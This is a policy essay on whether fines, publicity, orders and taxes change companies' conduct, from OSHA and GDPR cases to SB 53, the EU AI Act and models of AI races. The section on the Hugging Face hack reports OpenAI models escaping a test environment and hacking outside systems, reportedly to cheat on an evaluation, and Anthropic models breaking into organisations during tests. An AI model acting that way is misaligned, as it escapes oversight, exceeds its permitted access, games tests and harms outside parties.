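Regulators can extend a fine's effect to more employers by publicizing it. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, began to issue press releases about employers with penalties above a cutoff of about $40,000 in most regions. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses this cutoff as a natural experiment, because a workplace with a $41,000 penalty differs little from one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA usually told the local press about the first.

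Johnson compared later inspections of other workplaces in the two neighbourhoods. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations than they would otherwise have had. Injuries also fell, so employers probably did more than tidy their records. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

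The result is most reliable for penalties near $40,000 and for local employers who read about them. Its cause is open to debate. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared their workers would leave or make demands. But press releases also remind employers that inspectors are active nearby, so they may have raised the perceived chance of a fine as well as the shame of one.

Local publicity would add less for frontier developers, which the national press already covers. But they compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so how workers react could matter more to them than to a construction firm.

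Inspections have had mixed results, even in randomised studies. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspection reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspectors could issue fines on the same visit, so the study doesn't separate the effect of inspection from the effect of fines.

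*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator that raised the number of inspections at a random half of 960 plants. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding. The extra inspections mostly found moderate violations that the regulator did not intend to punish.

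*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, pooled results from several dozen studies of laws, punishments and regulation. Punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect on companies. Policies that combined several measures, such as inspections, sanctions and help with compliance, reduced offending more reliably, though the average effect was modest.

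The pooled results are less reliable because few of the studies were experiments, and because they group very different offences, from price-fixing to pollution. Finding no consistent effect could mean that fines don't deter companies, or that most of the fines studied were too small and too rare to show whether they do.

### Large fines that nobody has collected

Mills and workplaces are very different from companies with revenues above $100 billion. The best evidence on companies that large comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and lets authorities order a company to stop using data unlawfully. The EU AI Act sets fines for general-purpose models in the same way, but with a lower percentage.

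Authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, accounted for just over €4 billion of that. The Irish regulator had collected about €20 million of its fines, or roughly 0.5%.

Irish law prevents the regulator from collecting a fine until a court has confirmed it, and the companies have appealed against nearly all of the large ones. They will have to pay any fines the courts uphold, but until then they can use the money, and their managers may give less weight to a payment that their successors will make.

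Conduct is a better test than collection. Three well-known cases turned out quite differently.

| Case | Fine | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, sending Facebook users' data to the United States (2023) | €1.2 billion | Suspend transfers within five months | Meta appealed, and a new EU–US agreement soon gave transfers a legal basis |
| Meta, using personal data to target advertising (2023) | €390 million | Comply within three months | Meta changed its legal justification in April and began asking for consent in November |
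| Google, cookie choices in France (decision of December 2021) | €150 million | Make refusing as easy as accepting within three months, or pay €100,000 a day | Google added a "reject all" button in 2022 |

The largest fine, against Meta, led to the least visible change. Governments removed the legal problem with Meta's data transfers before the company had to stop them, so the case doesn't show whether it would have obeyed.

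In the advertising case, Meta responded to the €390 million fine by claiming a different legal ground for what it was already doing. Norway's regulator then temporarily banned the practice in July 2023 and fined Meta one million kroner, about $100,000, for each day it continued. In October European regulators extended the ban across the region, and Meta introduced a choice between consenting and paying for a subscription. The EU's highest court had also rejected Meta's main legal arguments in July, so the change can't be attributed to the bans alone. In 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the choice it had offered users, under a separate law on digital markets.

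Google's case arose under French cookie rules that operate alongside the GDPR. The threatened daily payment would have come to €36.5 million over a year, which is trivial for Google. It probably mattered less than the fact that the order was specific, anyone could check compliance by opening the website, and a button costs little to add. Google also complied narrowly. In 2025 the French regulator fined it another €325 million over advertisements in Gmail and the cookie choices it offered people opening an account.

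Evidence from smaller companies suggests that the threat of GDPR fines faded when regulators issued few of them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites. In the first week after the law took effect, the sites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, many of which collect visitors' data. By the end of 2018 the number had returned to its earlier level. This is only indirect evidence of falling compliance, because using a supplier is not necessarily a breach and the number might have risen further without the law.

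### Meta's estimate of the fines

*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (Reuters, November 2025) describes internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that compare the company's revenue from fraudulent ads with the penalty for running them. Companies seldom put such a comparison in writing.

According to Reuters, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that about 10% of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those that impersonate a brand or a public figure. Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam advertisements.

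At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion from these advertisements in just over seven weeks. Reuters also reported that managers had decided to act mainly in response to impending regulation. In early 2025, it reported, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15% of total revenue.

Meta banned advertisers from its platform only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers more for their advertisements instead of banning them. The higher prices were meant to discourage them, but Meta also earned more from each advertisement they bought.

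Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The documents also included targets for reducing the share of revenue from scam advertising.

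Stone's reply is partly fair. The $3.5 billion is revenue, and Meta would not lose all of it by enforcing its rules, because honest advertisers would buy some of the vacant space. Removing more scams would also block some legitimate customers by mistake, which adds to the cost. Reuters's account shows that people at Meta compared the two sums, but not that the comparison determined what the company did. Still, Stone's objections do not refute that people there made the comparison, and a company that gave no weight to the penalties for breaking the law would have had little reason to make it.

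### Why the same fine works on a mill and fails on a platform

One interpretation of these records is that companies treat fines as the price of breaking the rules. Meta's documents support this, as does the fact that carmakers paid fines for decades. On this view, Ireland's billions in uncollected fines have changed little because they are late, uncertain and small compared with the business they concern.

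The evidence from paper mills and workplaces supports a different view, that even modest fines change conduct if regulators are likely to detect a breach and others hear about the penalty. The carmakers BMW and Porsche are evidence against this view, because they kept paying published fines for shortfalls that regulators were certain to detect.

Most of the difference comes from how much a company gains by breaking the rule. A mill can often avoid a violation through better maintenance or closer attention, which may be less trouble than a fine, and an employer can put a guard on a machine. Redesigning a range of sports cars or turning away billions of dollars in advertising costs far more, and a fine large enough to get a mill manager's attention makes no difference to that decision. Google's cookie button is consistent with this, since a very large company made a cheap change under a small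 threat.

AI safety law contains both cheap and expensive duties. Publishing a framework, filing a summary or reporting an incident takes a frontier developer very little staff time, so modest fines could secure compliance with those duties if someone would notice an omission. Holding back a profitable model for another month of testing could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales. A $1 million penalty is small next to a loss of that size, which makes the decision more like Meta's case than the mills', however reliably the state detects the breach.

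## How AI companies have complied so far

If fines work best when compliance costs little, AI companies would be expected to publish most of the documents a law requires and to resist requirements that delay the release of a profitable model. The evidence so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software, two sets of voluntary promises, SB 53's first eleven months, the EU's first requests for information and one federal order. No government has yet tried an AI safety tax, so these cases can be used to compare strong, weak and no sanctions, but not to compare a mandate with a tax.

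| Duty or promise | Who had to meet it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, from July 2023: publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software and notify applicants | Employers in New York City that use such software | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| White House commitments of 2023: test models, protect them and report on them | 16 AI companies | None |
| Seoul commitments of 2024: publish a safety framework | 20 AI companies | None |
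| SB 53, from January 2026: publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025: document general-purpose models and reduce systemic risks | Providers of those models | None until August 2026, then fines and possible recall |
| Export-control directive, June 2026: cut off foreign nationals' access to two models | Anthropic | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |

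### A city law on hiring software

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose software selects half as many women as men complies by publishing that figure.

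For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, much as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

Outsiders can't work out a compliance rate from that 5%, because they can't tell which employers the law covers. A tool counts only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". The 14 audits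 would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it avoided using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found more audits, locating 44 reports that covered 116 audits by November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Some of that software does nothing the law covers, so the search did not settle how many employers should have published an audit.

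The fine for a single continuing violation can reach $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad result may cost an employer more. American regulators treat it as a rough sign of discrimination when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below four fifths. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A frontier developer that discloses an alarming test result could likewise help someone sue it.

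Employers that disclosed nothing also faced fairly little risk, because the city relied on complaints to enforce the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

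If the city catches one violation in 17 and fines it at the maximum rate for a full year, the expected penalty is about $32,000. The real figure was probably lower, because those reviews covered only employers that had published something. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But until now, employers have had little chance of being fined, even though their duty was clear and the fine was substantial.

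### Promises without a sanction

The White House commitments carried no fine, and the government set up no system to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies against a rubric, using public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. On protecting model files from theft, the companies averaged 17%. A company may keep good security measures secret, so the low score could partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

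At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve of them have published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, graded those twelve documents on 65 criteria. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 10% for only acknowledging it and 25% for partial coverage with limited information. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider", and the more important criteria carried more weight. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies had kept their promise to publish frameworks, but the frameworks fell well short of good risk management.

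A high score on either test would not prove that a company keeps its written commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

The leading AI companies, which faced no sanction, appear to have done better than employers subject to daily fines under Local Law 144. The comparison is unfair to the law because a disclosure score is not a compliance rate, and many of the employers may have had nothing to disclose. Journalists and researchers also watch a few famous AI companies far more closely than ordinary employers' careers pages, which may explain more of the difference than whether they faced a fine.

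### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Many large developers already published frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so their existence is weak evidence of the law's influence. The law added duties to follow the framework and to justify any material change within 30 days.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these documents and compared each change with the developer's own explanation of the revision. The explanations left out 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed.

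Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also less open about weakenings, failing to identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds had illustrated a substantial acceleration with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The revised threshold mentions only "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

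SB 53 did not visibly make developers more open about changes to their frameworks. They failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be chance. Developers may also have complied with the law, which requires them to justify a change to the framework but not to list every commitment that changed.

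Going by Zhu's counts, developers appear to have begun promising more. They added 52 commitments in the six revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 121 in the six completed afterwards, while the number they weakened, removed or moved barely changed, from 113 to 117. But Meta made 57 of the 121 additions, and EU duties had begun a few months before California's, so the increase may have little to do with SB 53.

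xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. Zhu does not accuse it of breaking the law, and the document that counts under SB 53 may be a different one. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a separate compliance framework, and moved its commitments on security audits there from its main safety policy. A company with two documents can limit its legal exposure by making fewer promises in the one that binds it.

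The study has two weaknesses. Much of the coding was done by Claude language models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, was the only person who checked the models' work. The finding that most changes weaken commitments held up when different Claude models coded a sample.

### A disputed release

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

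Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

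A company's duty to follow its own framework is hard to enforce in cases like this, because an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had misread it.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

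A developer must generally report a loss of control over a model only if it leads to injury or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A developer can therefore comply fully with the reporting duty without disclosing a near miss. California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet compare the number of reports with the number of known incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

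State officials turned to older laws instead. On 4 August, several states told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

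The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation does not apply to either claim. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is the state's most prominent AI safety case so far, and no court has yet ruled on whether general laws can support such an order against an AI developer.

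OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta's office. Its complaint about being singled out has some basis. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

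OpenAI made at least one expensive change before California sued. In August it said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the company may have paused to comply with the law. But a $1 million fine is unlikely to explain the pause if it cost as much as OpenAI says. OpenAI may have been responding to the embarrassing failure it had just suffered, or to state officials' threats of action under other laws. It may also have thought the model too dangerous to keep working on without better controls.

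The same month, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also burden smaller competitors. A company that has already paid for safeguards gains if the law makes its rivals pay too, so it has a reason to support a mandate even if it feels no obligation to obey one.

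### The EU's first requests for information

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither choice broke the law, but the Act's duties apply to every provider whether or not it signs.

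Signing still affects how much regulators can see. Zhu explains that signatories must send the Commission's AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days, along with a list of changes. The office could then compare successive versions itself instead of relying on a company's announcement.

In the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the EU AI Act was a mandate with no sanction in force, and many companies did not meet its paperwork duty to publish a summary of their training data. In late August 2026, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published this summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

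Some of those companies may not have been late, because the Act allows more time for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The Commission has not said how many companies published a summary, so the figure of 30 doesn't give a compliance rate. It still suggests that companies can neglect a duty to publish that costs little to meet when nobody can punish them for it.

Another set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help it learn about skipped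 tests that published documents would not reveal.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also said publicly that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and told providers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, officials were still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these powers, so companies have no precedent for judging how likely either is.

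### Documents and conduct

The main observed effect of binding AI rules so far has been the production of documents, partly because documents are easier to observe than other effects. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a company has published a framework, but finding out whether the company follows it takes access to its records, staff and models. SB 53 may have led developers to run tests that outsiders can't see, or developers may be skipping tests they promised to run. Illinois's audits could help to answer that from 2028.

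An official order produced the clearest change in conduct. Three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the federal government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the models. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Anthropic did more than the order required and gave up all sales of its two newest models while the suspension lasted.

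Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was unjustified. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. A developer that disagreed as strongly with a $1 million fine could have paid it and kept selling.

One case can't show how much of Anthropic's response came from the order itself. Anthropic may also have complied because export-control law carries criminal penalties and the government could easily have noticed if the models had stayed online. Switching off a model is also easier to define and check than testing it well. The case also shows that a mistaken order can harm customers. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, every customer lost access to both models for little gain in safety, whereas a mistaken fine would have cost only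 the company money.

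## What penalty, tax or order would bind a frontier AI developer

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine has to be far larger to change such a company's decisions. How much larger depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to have to pay.

### How large a fine would have to be

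Suppose a developer gains $200 million by skipping a safety test, mainly because it can start selling a new model a few weeks earlier. The regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the omission and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning the case and collecting the fine. The developer therefore has a 25% chance of paying. Assume that it considers only money, gets no benefit of its own from the test and owes nothing more once it has paid the fine.

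The developer runs the test only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds the $200 million gain. If the chance of being fined is 25%, the fine must exceed $800 million.

At those odds, a penalty capped at $1 million deters only violations that gain the developer less than $250,000. To obtain an $800 million penalty, California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that one skipped test counted as more than 800 violations. New York's cap is higher for repeat violations, so 268 would be enough there.

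The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover can be large enough to bind a developer. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, which is enough if the chance of paying is 25% but not if it is 20%. The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's revenue, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

| Turnover | Maximum fine at 3% | Expected fine at a 25% chance | Expected fine at a 20% chance | Chance needed to outweigh a $200 million gain |
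|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.59 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | $138 million | $34 million | $28 million | Even certainty is too little |
| $30 billion (round figure) | $900 million | $225 million | $180 million | 22% |
| $33.24 billion (Anthropic, first nine months of 2026) | $997 million | $249 million | $199 million | 20% |
| $50.2 billion (Anthropic, 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third) | $1,506 million | $377 million | $301 million | 13% |

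The EU cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it is weakest against a company that has only just started to grow quickly. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not have exceeded $138 million, which is less than the assumed gain, while a fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion.

The gain from non-compliance also tends to grow with the company. If a month's delay costs a developer profit equal to 10% of its monthly revenue, it loses about 0.83% of its annual revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue then deters the developer only if the chance of paying it exceeds about 28%, however large the company is.

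Other losses from getting caught reduce the fine needed. If the developer would also lose $300 million from lawsuits and departing customers, a fine of just over $500 million would be enough.

### Delay, races and ruin

The calculation assumes that the developer pays at once. If it pays after five years and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine must rise from $800 million to about $1.3 billion. If it could earn 30% a year, the fine must be almost $3 billion. A turnover cap offsets some of the effect of delay for a growing company, because the maximum fine rises with turnover during the case.

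Being first to release a new model may also be worth more than any fine the law allows. Suppose skipping the test raises a developer's chance of winning a market worth $100 billion in profit by five percentage points. The expected gain is $5 billion, so if the developer has a 25% chance of having to pay the fine, the fine must exceed $20 billion to deter it. A cap of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large only for a company with a turnover above $667 billion.

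How large a fine must be, though, depends on whether developers want to race or only feel forced to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but if these leaders would really prefer to slow down as long as their rivals do, the games that Bohnet and Cooter compared suggest that a much smaller fine could be enough.

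A national fine leaves a developer exposed to foreign rivals that the law doesn't reach, and many American politicians object to safety rules for this reason. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI's risks to national security call for stronger rules, and that countries which abandon safeguards to win a race all become more vulnerable. That is a good reason for governments to regulate, but it doesn't reduce what a company could gain by skipping a safety test. EU law partly avoids this competitive problem because it covers foreign developers that sell in Europe.

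A catastrophe could also cost more than a developer is worth. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Suppose a test costs $200 million, and skipping it adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $3 trillion of damage. The expected damage from skipping the test is $300 million, so society is better off if the company runs it. But shareholders can lose only $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is $150 million, and a company that considers only that loss will skip the test.

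Such a company is judgment-proof. Doubling the damages owed to victims would not change its decision, because it could not pay even the original sum. A fine for skipping the test largely avoids this problem, because the government can impose it before any disaster and a company of that size can pay $800 million.

Companies can also limit their losses by putting their AI in a separate corporation. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes making companies fully liable for harm from their AI unless they do this. Avi-Yonah expects every AI company to do so, as companies did with asbestos, and welcomes this because the government could then tax the AI separately. But a corporate shell with few assets could not pay a large fine or damages, so a law would have to hold the parent company responsible for both.

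### Sanctions in models of an AI race

In formal models of AI races, the usual sanction is a loss of speed rather than a fine. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers competing for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety work and moves at normal speed. A reckless one skips this work and moves *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

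If both are careful, they share the prize. If both are reckless, they share it *s* times as soon but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Together they therefore do better by being careful if

(1 − *p*)*s* < 1.

Each developer is harder to persuade on its own, because a reckless developer with a careful rival takes the whole prize. The model assumes that developers copy whatever has worked for others. Careful conduct then prevails without a rule only if

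(1 − *p*)*s* < 1/3.

If recklessness makes a developer 50% faster, developers in the model are careful anyway when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they are reckless even though both would gain from being careful. Below 33%, recklessness is the better choice for everyone in the model.

Slowing down every reckless developer makes the middle range safer, but a strong sanction also prevents risk-taking below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They propose letting developers pledge to be careful and punishing only those who break the pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. If one refuses, a rival who was willing to pledge acts recklessly, so the refuser gains no advantage over that rival. In the model, this makes developers more careful in the middle range without suppressing risk-taking below it.

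SB 53 also punishes broken promises, but each developer writes its own, whereas the pledge in the model has fixed terms.

The warning about over-regulation depends heavily on the model's definition of harm. In the model, a disaster deprives the reckless developer of its prize but harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of one can look acceptable. If a disaster could kill people outside the company, the case for punishing recklessness is much stronger than the model implies.

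*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends this model to private regulators that the government licenses to check developers. A good regulator spends 1 unit more than a poor one and catches 60% of reckless developers, while a poor one catches none. A developer that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a careful one. Developers know which kind of regulator they face.

Suppose the government pays regulators 1.2 units, but only when they catch a reckless developer. Developers behave well under a good regulator, so it catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing, and developers become reckless again. If the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from those that miss reckless conduct, a good regulator keeps a profit of 0.2 units and many regulators stay good. The government still needs its own inspectors to find the cases that regulators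 miss.

Bova and colleagues find that a low detection rate calls for a harsher slowdown, just as it calls for a larger fine, and that over-regulation is no longer a major concern once AI can do enough harm to outsiders. They consider it implausible that a government would bar a powerful company from the market altogether, and point out that Microsoft stayed in its markets after its antitrust cases. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 suggests that a temporary halt is more realistic.

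Neither model uses data from real developers, so the percentages are only illustrations, and the form of the sanction is more instructive. A company may treat a fine as a cost of winning, but a halt takes away the lead it gained by cheating. If skipping a test gains a month and has a 25% chance of being punished, the halt must last more than four months to deter it, assuming that every month of lead is worth the same.

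### When a low standard makes AI less safe

Legislators must also decide which company a duty should cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

In the simplest example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and each company contributes 0.25 if they split revenue equally. If the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the general developer contributes nothing, because it knows that the specialist must reach the minimum anyway, and safety falls to 0.49. With the same split, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38.

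Safety doubles if the law instead requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the finished product. Both companies also earn more, because neither could otherwise trust the other to make the extra effort.

Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strict enough for everyone to comply, so a "weak" rule in their model sets a low standard rather than a small fine. Their result supports placing duties on frontier developers, as the main AI safety laws do. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, regulates only the employers that use the software.

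### Proposals to tax unsafe AI and reward safe AI

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (2025), by University of Alabama law professors Eyal and Arbel, sets out the most detailed plan for using the tax system. They argue that developers keep the profits from powerful models while the public bears the harm. They propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, along with escalating tax penalties for companies that miss safety standards. Revenue from the penalties would fund public safety research.

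Under the penalties described in a review by the tax scholar Narotzki, a developer would pay a surcharge for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. It would also have to repay earlier tax benefits if its system had a serious safety failure.

Eyal and Arbel model these charges on Pigouvian taxes, which make a company pay for the harm it does to others. But a surcharge for missing a required standard is a penalty, even if the tax code calls it a tax. Tax officials would also have to establish that the harm was preventable or foreseeable, much as a regulator does when it seeks a fine, so the surcharge would lose much of the speed and certainty of an ordinary tax.

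The published version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), emphasises rewards. Its abstract lists credits for research, incentives for customers and the recovery of benefits from unsafe developers, but no escalating penalties. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) argues that rewards are politically appealing because they don't require senators to defend restrictions on American companies. That argument may have weakened since the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, although divided government makes their passage uncertain.

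A tax credit would do little to stop a developer from skipping a test that delays a release. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a 25% credit for safety research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. Suppose that $10 million of the $200 million gain from skipping a test is the cost of the test itself, and the rest is profit from an earlier release. The credit would be worth $2.5 million, so the developer would still gain $197.5 million by skipping the test.

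Tax credits are better suited to research that developers neglect. Arbel cites the US tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases, which preceded hundreds of approvals. Arbel also notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%. A credit might change how a company divides its resources, even if the company hardly needs the money.

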